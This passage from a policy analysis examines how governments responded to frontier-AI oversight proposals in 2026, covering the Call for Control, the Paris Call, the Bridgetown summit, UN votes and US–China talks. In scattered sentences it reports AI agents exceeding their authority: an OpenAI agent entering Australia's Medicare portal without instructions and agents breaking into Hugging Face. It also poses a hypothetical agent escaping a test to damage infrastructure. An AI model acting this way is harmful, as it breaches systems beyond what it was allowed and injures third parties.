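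Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said publicly that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, and that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. His argument was about disorder, and he expressed no fear of domination. Australia may have had a more immediate reason. Anthony Albanese's office learned of the Medicare breach two days before his name appeared under a text about AI systems gaining unauthorised access, though he may well have agreed to sign before he knew about the breach.

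The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted by Global Issues, said that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November. Twelve new states in two months is respectable growth for a voluntary statement, though about five in six UN members had not signed. Gill did not name the new signatories, so the regional and income figures above cover only the states that signed at launch.

### The absentees

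India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Indonesia had not joined as of September. It is unclear from Gill's total whether any of them is among the twelve states that joined later. Their motives mostly have to be inferred, because governments rarely explain why they ignored an open letter.

A government that did not sign the Call for Control at its launch can still support much of it, as the French case suggests. France did not sign at the launch, but two days later it chaired the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, and in November President Macron issued a declaration that lists the Call among the efforts it builds on. Macron evidently accepted much of the Call's substance. He may have wanted to lead his own initiative, but that is a guess.

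Britain had a rival plan. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the week of the launch, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency. He did not give this as a reason for staying out of the Call, but it is fair to infer that Britain preferred a process it would chair, particularly as he repeated the plan in November.

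Japan's position is less clear. After the Paris meeting in November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for more cooperation on assessing risks but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), a brief second-hand account. If so, Japan may be wary of an institution that sets a single standard and content with the Hiroshima code. South Korea's own AI industry, or its focus on sharing benefits, could explain its absence, but its government gave neither as a reason.

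The explanation for India in The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) is likewise a commentator's inference. India has consistently argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capability between countries. The commentary notes that the Call echoes this concern and concludes that India preferred to keep its options open. It also warns that if India waits, Washington and Beijing could settle between themselves what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold", leaving India to accept their definitions. This is a good argument for joining the discussion early, though India could do so without signing a text that other governments had drafted.

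There is less evidence about Brazil and Indonesia. Both have objected to the unequal terms of nuclear control, so they might distrust an AI agency that treated states unequally. But those objections are weak evidence of their views on AI, and the Call contains no inspection rules that either could find unfair.

Of the 13 governments whose September speeches were classified above, only South Africa and Türkiye were among the first to sign the Call. Pakistan and Belize, which clearly expressed fears of both disorder and domination, were not among them, and neither was Barbados. Most of the first signatories were governments that wanted protection and had less reason to fear whoever would provide it. This may partly reflect whom Støre and Stubb asked first, since they had 22 names ready on the first day and presumably started with governments they knew well.

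### The Paris Call

Macron's declaration of 9 November, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, is more detailed, and companies signed it as well as governments. Of its six original state signatories, only France had not signed the Call for Control in September. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Several of these make image, video or business tools and do not train frontier models. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the US did not sign.

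Governments, developers and researchers agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color reports that the evaluations would cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. They would draw on a network of national testing bodies that started in 2024 with ten members, of which Kenya was the only African one. The signatories also promised to improve early warning of serious incidents. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers are to publish the known risks of their models.

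Policymakers also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This may be the most valuable line in the declaration for a country without AI companies. If an American AI agent shut down a hospital in Bahrain today, the hospital might have no court that would accept its claim and no defendant that had to pay.

The Paris Call asks for less than the Call for Control does on institutions. Its signatories agreed only to study a mechanism for international cooperation. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that no single state, company or international organization can manage all the risks, which is true but avoids putting anyone in charge. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. The French campaign group CeSIA said the declaration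 lacked enforcement power.

The declaration was open to other signatories. Gill said on 20 November that 17 states and ten developers had endorsed it. Three days later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). One more state and one more company may have joined in between, or Macron may have counted leaders where Gill counted states. By either count, support among governments had roughly tripled in two weeks.

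Macron also argued that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition of market access. This would give a voluntary text some force, and it suits non-frontier states because many of them have customers. Google and Meta, which did not sign in November, would have to accept the principles or lose sales.

France could not easily do this alone, since the European Union makes the rules for its single market. The news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* found no EU officials on the list of participants in the Paris meeting and asked whether Macron was bypassing the Union. The threat would be serious if the Commission took up his proposal, but much weaker if it came from Bahrain or Finland alone, because a company might leave. The condition would also be easy to meet until somebody turned the principles into tests that a model could fail. If the EU wrote those tests by itself, poorer countries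 would depend somewhat less on American companies but more on European standards.

### The Bridgetown summit

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. The Caribbean had no signatory at the launch of the Call for Control. Guterres told the summit that 111 of the countries at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI, close to the 118 his advisory body had counted two years earlier.

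Gill argued beforehand that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or respond when something goes wrong. He cited the World Bank's finding that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An incident like the one in Australia could therefore go unnoticed in a poor country, or the developer might find nobody to notify.

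At the close, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply it. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung reports that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year and that it would include reporting of serious incidents across borders. The UN's news report gives no deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to press governments to keep to any timetable.

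Gill said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Guterres wanted compatible national approaches instead of one model for all. Such a framework is easier to accept than an inspecting agency, especially for India or Japan, because each government would keep control at home. It is also weaker where the danger is greatest. Kenya could use the framework to test the models it buys, but it would have no right to inspect a laboratory in California unless the United States allowed it.

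The summit produced no negotiated text, and its organisers had not planned one. The closing statement was a political appeal by the two hosts and included no firm funding for the help they proposed. It was unclear who would formally support the appeal. Berliner Zeitung saw no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing, although the UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. Military uses were not on the agenda.

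Mottley made the most specific demands. When asked, she said a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, which "has to be a condition of the sale". Like Macron, she wanted to use her country's position as a buyer to set terms, but Barbados has about 280,000 people and a company could do without their business. Unless larger buyers made the same demand, she would have trouble getting the clause into a contract.

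The switch and the payment deal with different dangers. Cutting off a model would protect Barbados if a system it had bought malfunctioned, but would not stop an agent from attacking the bank from a server abroad, as the Medicare agent did in Australia. To deal with such an attack, Barbados would need the cross-border liability that the Paris signatories promised to clarify, or an inspector who could find the fault before the agent got out.

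### Would enforcing existing law work faster?

AlgorithmWatch objected that existing law could restrain developers, while a world treaty would take years. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the aim of the Call for Control but said that the world was losing control of the companies rather than the technology, according to cash.ch. He thought that prison sentences for top executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

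Spielkamp is probably right about how long negotiations would take. A group of mostly like-minded states took about two years to draft the Council of Europe's AI convention. The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit governments extended them to 2028. Negotiating an AI institution with powers of inspection would be more like the weapons talks, because it would involve military and commercial secrets in the two frontier states.

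Spielkamp's claim about existing law is only partly convincing. The EU's AI Act has placed safety duties on the makers of the most capable models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026, about seven weeks before he spoke. It was early to complain that nobody enforced that part of the law. The maximum fine for these companies is normally 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, so a fine of €1 billion would require a turnover of more than €33 billion. The Act does not provide for prison sentences. It also applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, and less to an internal version like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

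Laws against hacking may also be hard to apply, because they usually require that a person meant to gain access. A prosecutor would have to show whose intention it was when an agent broke in without instructions. The legal uncertainty over the Medicare breach is an example. New liability statutes might close this gap sooner than a treaty could, which supports Spielkamp's preference for national action more than his confidence in existing laws.

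The larger difficulty is that only the European Union and the United States can use his remedy. If the EU fined a developer for poor security, Barbados and Kenya would be safer too, perhaps within months. But they could not start a case themselves, and they would have no recourse if the EU lost interest or the United States threatened tariffs in return. For them, a slow institution in which they have a vote could be worth pursuing alongside quick enforcement by someone else. The European Commission can also pursue both, since it signed the Call for Control and can already fine the companies.

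## How have they voted on AI at the United Nations?

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, so Barbados's vote counts as much as that of the United States. Members made five notable decisions on civilian AI between March 2024 and November 2026. They made the first three by consensus, meaning no government asked for a vote. They voted on only the last two, and neither concerned the control of frontier developers.

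### Consensus in 2024

The United States led the first resolution on AI, which the General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. Members called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and for respect for human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI systems. More than 120 other states backed the draft, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China led the second resolution, in July 2024, in which members urged other countries to help developing ones gain access to AI. It had 140 supporters, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The two frontier states co-sponsored each other's resolutions.

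Sponsoring a draft is slightly better evidence of a government's views than joining a consensus, because a sponsor has to add its name. On these figures, at least a third of the UN's members must have sponsored both drafts. Many governments therefore saw no conflict between safety principles and help for poorer countries. The American text covered how developers design and build AI, which includes frontier models, but neither resolution assigned anyone to check on AI laboratories.

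### What the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue can do

In September 2024 UN members agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on technology. They took almost a year to settle the details. The UN General Assembly adopted these without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

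The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them.

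The Panel writes one summary report a year, and shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can warn of a growing danger but cannot tell governments how to respond. They also work from existing research. Much of the research on frontier models comes from the companies that build them, and the Panel has no power to demand a company's test results or examine a model itself.

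The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It takes place in Geneva or New York, alongside another UN event. Its subjects include safe AI systems, capacity-building, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting.

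The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are also to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Their results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Many governments later opposed Russia's draft partly because of this timetable.

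Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can set a standard, inspect a data centre or penalise anyone. Both deal only with civilian AI, and resolution 79/325 does not mention frontier models or capability thresholds. The Panel could still help a later oversight body. A treaty with thresholds would need experts that many countries trust to judge whether a model had crossed one, and the Assembly has at least approved the Panel's members.

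An earlier draft would have given governments more control over the Panel. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly that would have met twice a year. The plenary would have commented on the Panel's work and elected ten members of a committee to choose the experts. The final resolution has no plenary and instead has the Panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

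Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and in July 2025 circulated a fourth revised draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline (Chan Valverde, 2025). When the Assembly adopted the final version, the European Union welcomed the consensus and stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, also supported the text but warned other governments not to mistake the group's flexibility in the talks for a retreat on capacity-building or "meaningful participation", according to the UN summary of the meeting.

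### What the Assembly voted on in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Panel, which it had established by consensus six months earlier. Member states voted only on the list of names, and they did so because the United States asked for a recorded vote. A commentary in Global Times (2026), a Chinese newspaper, mistakenly describes this as a vote to establish the Panel.

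According to the UN summary, the vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his role at a state-owned bank. The summary includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

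Close allies of the United States welcomed the Panel. Cyprus spoke in favour on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea. Britain urged the experts to publish their working methods. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for the "fair inclusion" of developing countries in AI governance and regretted that anyone had called a vote. According to AP (2026), Guterres said the Panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

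The vote is good evidence that very different governments accept a UN role in assessing AI, even when Washington objects. But support was less broad than the margin of 117 to two suggests, because 72 members did not vote. Most of them had presumably gone along with the Panel's creation in August, so their absence is not a sign of opposition. Some may have had no delegate in the room, and others may have preferred not to annoy Washington over a list of names. The vote also placed no new duty on the 117 supporters.

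### The first Global Dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the Panel released its preliminary report. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts presented evidence of human rights violations, greater harm to children and women, and damage to democratic institutions. Guterres announced a child safety pledge, an initiative on environmental transparency, a capacity-building network and a Global Fund for AI.

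Hickok and her co-authors campaign for AI rules based on human rights, so they may have picked the findings closest to their concerns. But Guterres's four initiatives also dealt mainly with the use of AI, its environmental effects and access to it. None of the four would let a government find out what a frontier developer was training.

Guterres later said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries in Geneva were new to discussions on AI, but he can hardly have meant this literally. If 140 states supported China's resolution in 2024, at most 53 UN members did not, so at least 58 of the 111 had already backed a UN text on AI. He probably meant that they had been absent from the summits and smaller groups. If so, the number is evidence that many governments will come to a meeting on AI when the UN invites them, but not of what they want from it.

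### Russia's draft of November 2026

The second recorded vote was much closer. On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru gives the draft's title as support for the functioning of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

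Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Russian outlets give 42, apparently relying on Russia's delegation and state news agencies, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing a UN press release. The higher figure may be a mistake, because EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade text approved at the same time. But 47 would mean that 183 states took part, close to the 184 in the trade vote, while 42 would mean 178. The official voting record should show which is right. On either count, the 79 states in favour were a minority of those taking part, but the draft passed because UN committees ignore abstentions when calculating a majority.

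The Russian draft resolution approved by a General Assembly committee has 13 paragraphs. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), citing Russia's delegation, lists its main points as the UN's central role in coordinating global discussion of AI, technology transfer, digital sovereignty and a narrower digital divide. Vedomosti adds that the sponsors wanted to prevent a handful of companies and states from monopolising AI, and that they left out military uses. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* quotes a clause on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. None of these accounts mentions testing frontier models, inspecting developers or limiting training. The draft therefore dealt mainly with access to AI and where governments should discuss it.

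The table shows the votes that are clear from news reports, assuming that the draft's sponsors voted for it and that all 27 EU members voted against it.

| UN regional group | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Burkina Faso, Egypt | None known | Zambia |
| Asia and the Pacific | China, India, Iran, North Korea, Qatar | Cyprus, Japan | None known |
| Eastern Europe | Belarus, Russia | 11 EU members | None known |
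| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Mexico, Nicaragua | Paraguay | None known |
| Western Europe and others | None known | 15 EU members, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, United States | None known |

The countries named here account for 36 of the 57 votes against but only 12 of the 79 in favour. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) is the source for most of those 12. The opposition was largely Western, and Japan and Paraguay are the known exceptions.

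Many developing countries did not support the draft. At most 77 of its 79 votes came from the 134-member Group of 77, since Russia and Belarus are not members. At least 57 of the group's members therefore voted against the draft, abstained or stayed away. Not all of them were absent, because the committee approved the trade text by 134 votes to three.

### Why so many governments held back

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said some states had opposed the draft's priority on helping developing countries and its concern about the concentration of technology, RAPSI reports. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* reports his claim that Western resistance was strongest on technology sharing and development aid.

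The United States objected to the wording, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It may have meant open-source software, because RAPSI reports complaints during the talks that Russia gave this too much attention. But EU governments had already accepted a discussion of open-source models and capacity-building in resolution 79/325. In late 2025 the same committee also approved a text on information and communications technologies for sustainable development, and a UN General Assembly voting record lists only Argentina and the United States against it, with Israel abstaining. Proposals to help developing countries do not normally attract 57 opponents. The language on monopolies may have been harder to accept, though EconoTimes reports no objection to it.

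Russia's sponsorship probably lost the draft some votes, as did North Korea's and Belarus's co-sponsorship. Many European governments have avoided supporting Russian initiatives since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But a connection with Russia doesn't always lead to mass opposition. On the day it created the Panel, the Assembly also approved a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics in which Russia is the largest member, by 114 votes to one, with 19 abstentions. The comparison is only partial, because that text was a routine update that Tajikistan introduced.

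The opponents complained mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote proved the text lacked consensus.

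Their complaint makes sense given the timetable in resolution 79/325. Governments had agreed to look for common understandings through the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue, but Russia wanted them to take stock of the first year in a negotiated resolution that it had drafted. RAPSI reports that during the talks, delegations accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations and quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting. Russia denied duplicating any process and said it had removed the most disputed passages.

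Norway's vote is the clearest sign that opponents of the Russian draft were not rejecting the UN. It voted no two months after its prime minister launched a call for a new institution to oversee frontier AI. Finland, which initiated the call with Norway, is an EU member and presumably also voted no. Both governments could want more UN oversight and still object to Russia's way of steering the UN's existing work.

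Procedure is the best-supported explanation for most of the stated opposition to the draft. Procedural objections can hide political ones, but Mexico voted for the draft and still called on governments to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. It had no opposing vote to excuse, so at least some of the concern was genuine. Sponsorship probably made governments less willing to overlook the procedural problem, and wording seems to have mattered most to the United States.

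The abstentions are harder to explain. Zambia, which abstained, said that developing and least developed countries had no secured funds to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Under Resolution 79/325, their travel depends on voluntary donors, and the UN is expected to support the Panel and the Dialogue within its existing resources. So Zambia was asking for a UN process that poorer countries could afford to join. The other forty or so abstainers may have had different reasons.

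The committee's approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, which was due to consider the draft in December. No vote had been reported by early December. Since the same states sit in both bodies, the Assembly will probably adopt the text, though the vote totals may change.

### What the votes have in common

| Date | Decision | Who led it | Result | Demands on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
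| March 2024 | Principles for safe AI | United States | No vote | General and voluntary |
| July 2024 | Cooperation on capacity-building | China | No vote | None |
| August 2025 | Terms for the Panel and the Dialogue | Costa Rica and Spain | No vote | None |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | Secretary-General | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | None |
| November 2026 | Russian text on the Panel and the Dialogue, in committee | Russia | 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | None reported |

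The two recorded votes on the Panel were only nine months apart, but the number of opponents rose from two to 57. It is unlikely that 55 governments turned against the UN's role in AI in that time, so neither tally is a reliable measure of support for international oversight.

Paraguay is the only non-frontier state that voted no both times. It may have done so because it opposes UN governance of AI or only because it values its ties with Washington, and the two votes alone don't show which.

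Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar supported a Russian draft that warned against the concentration of AI and affirmed digital sovereignty. Their votes are consistent with a fear of domination, and India's is also consistent with its foreign minister's remarks in September about national control. But a government might also have voted for the draft to support the UN, to obtain technology or to please Moscow. Norway opposed the draft and signed the Call for Control, which India had not signed at its launch. India and Norway may still agree on more than these choices suggest, because the Call did not mention digital sovereignty and the draft's sponsors did not mention verification when they described it.

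UN members have not yet held a recorded vote on whether frontier developers should have to accept outside inspection. The 2027 consultations could bring such a vote closer if governments name oversight of frontier models as one of their shared priorities. Governments could also agree on training and internet access and leave out frontier development.

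## How do they respond to oversight led by the United States or China?

On 24 September 2026, the day after the Security Council discussed frontier AI, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed to hold regular talks about the technology's risks. The UN's other 191 members had no part in the agreement. Each power also makes its own offers to other countries. China has founded an AI organization headquartered in Shanghai. The United States rejects any global regulator but offers its partners a more secure place in the chip supply chain.

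### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The talks go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when both leaders wanted their governments to discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

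According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to open a communication channel for incidents, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

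The announced terms fall far short of oversight because they include no rules for developers, required tests, capability threshold or inspections. The fact sheet also does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, so it is unclear when either government should use the channel. An AI agent that entered a foreign statistics portal by accident might qualify, or the two governments might reserve the channel for something like an attack on a power grid.

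Bessent has said that later talks could go further and cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he told a New York audience he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would bring the dialogue closer to oversight, though each government would still be checking only its own companies.

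The two governments already differ on whether the talks should lead to broader international governance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said Beijing wanted the UN to have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance. China risks little by saying this while Washington is blocking such a system.

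### The meeting in Shenzhen

The exchange due in November appears to have been part of Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November in Shenzhen, where they were attending a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It mentions no new agreement on AI.

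The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its published account. The new understanding would cover far more weapons, but so far it depends on Bessent's description, and he did not explain what would make an action "major".

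Such descriptions warrant a little caution. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Guo was still saying "artificial intelligence" a few days later, and so was China's state news agency in November.

The incident channel was also unfinished eight weeks after the two sides announced it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that they still had to settle its details in the following days. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

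Trump and Xi also held a three-way meeting in Shenzhen with President Putin of Russia. Their joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. In its third point, the three presidents called state consent and the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. Governments that dislike an international court judging their officials will probably also dislike international inspectors in their most valuable laboratories.

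### How other governments and commentators reacted

There is little evidence of what other governments think of the US–China dialogue, and most of it is indirect. Pakistan's objection to leaving decisions to a few capitals fits the talks well, but its foreign minister raised it the day before the White House summit and was speaking about frontier AI in general. The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on ‘Peace Declaration’* reports that smaller countries, which it does not name, feared that the three powers would shape decisions affecting them without their participation. Those fears were about security and economic interests in general.

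The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump's growing closeness to Xi and Putin raised new questions among American allies. An ally that depends on Washington for both defence and AI models has reason to ask what Washington might trade away in a deal with Beijing.

Governments' actions after September are better evidence. More states joined the Call for Control, the Paris Call followed in November, and Barbados hosted its summit with the UN. Some of these plans probably predated the White House meeting, so they were not necessarily a reaction against it. But these governments would have had little reason to continue if they had thought the US–China talks were enough.

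Commentators were more direct. An article in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, accused the two powers of building "a private room for themselves" while middle powers were asking for a system open to all. It warned that talks about strategic stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else. It also compared the incident channel unfavourably with the 1963 Moscow–Washington hotline, which it said worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

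That comparison overrates the old hotline and slightly underrates the new one. The first serious use of the Moscow–Washington line, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, did not involve a nuclear incident. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship, which Moscow could have mistaken for something worse. A hotline can be useful for such explanations even without an agreed list of incidents, though a definition would make it harder for a government to stay silent about an embarrassing one.

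An Indonesian commentary in The Jakarta Post in October described the summit's outcome on AI as crisis communication and "not governance". Southeast Asian countries are about to use American and Chinese systems in banking, logistics, public administration and critical infrastructure, but their regional association, ASEAN, is not part of the talks. Many of these countries also struggle to test advanced models. The writer calls the talks prudent but concludes that they cannot replace safeguards within the region.

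The two commentators agree that the US-China dialogue does too little for their countries, but they want different remedies. The Indian writer wants India to help define the terms, and hopes the dialogue will eventually connect to a wider system that others can audit. The Indonesian writer is more interested in what ASEAN can do for itself. India's size may explain some of the difference, since India has a better chance than any single ASEAN country of getting the United States and China to listen. Neither article is a statement of government policy.

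### Why the talks might still help

There is a good case for starting oversight with the United States and China, because only they can order most of the leading laboratories to stop an activity, as Washington did when it forced two Anthropic models offline in June. Neither Norway nor all the signatories of the Call for Control together could have done that. A treaty among the other 191 countries could restrict the sale and use of frontier models, but training would continue in California and Hangzhou unless Washington and Beijing agreed to limit it.

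An incident channel could also protect countries that are not part of it. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick message explaining that a company's test had gone wrong and that the company was shutting down the agent could prevent an exchange of cyberattacks that would spread well beyond the two countries. The first part of this scenario is realistic, since OpenAI's agents have already entered an Australian government portal and broken into Hugging Face.

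Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or worsen a war. A warning through the channel would also have to wait until the company detected the problem. OpenAI may have been unaware of the Medicare breach for weeks, and Washington could hardly have warned anyone during that time. If an agent had entered a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might well have found it first and judged for itself what had happened.

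The channel would not have helped Australia either. The United States and China have agreed to alert each other, but neither has announced that it will pass warnings to third countries. If an AI agent broke into an Indonesian bank, the two countries might never discuss it in their talks unless the damage threatened American or Chinese security.

The dialogue has so far been a poor example of great-power domination. Washington and Beijing could dominate other countries through it only by making rules there and imposing them, and Kratsios has ruled out anything like global governance. Trump wrote before the White House summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune. Other states can reasonably complain that the two governments able to restrain frontier developers are talking to each other but have not promised to restrain them. What each power does on its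 own gives other states more reason to fear domination.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation body in July 2025. A year later, on the eve of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Two Shanghai researchers, Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi, describe it as an independent intergovernmental body in an opinion article for ECNS (2026), an English-language Chinese state media site. It is therefore not part of the UN, though the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

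Hao and Liu name five of the signatories: Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at the conference. Those 28 countries and China are probably the 29 signatories.

WAICO's mandate is to coordinate a global framework for AI governance and to help the Global South build capacity. Hao and Liu argue that most developing countries see AI mainly as an opportunity and need affordable computing power, open-source models and trained people more than restrictions. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, that would be about seven places a year for each country. This could considerably help a small regulator with no AI specialists, but it would not give a country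 like Kenya or Laos the means to evaluate frontier models by itself.

Some people from poorer countries share this order of priorities. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to take up the technology. Enkhbayar left office many years ago and does not speak for Mongolia's government, but Nigeria's vice-president expressed a similar view to the General Assembly in September. Thailand's prime minister told the conference that emerging economies must be "active contributors to the AI future" rather than consumers of other people's technology.

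China also addresses the fear of gatekeeping. It insists that safety must not become an excuse for cutting countries off from technology, which is almost exactly what Pakistan argues. This principle suits China because its companies cannot buy the best American chips. A developing country may still agree with it, since American export rules can affect its own data centres.

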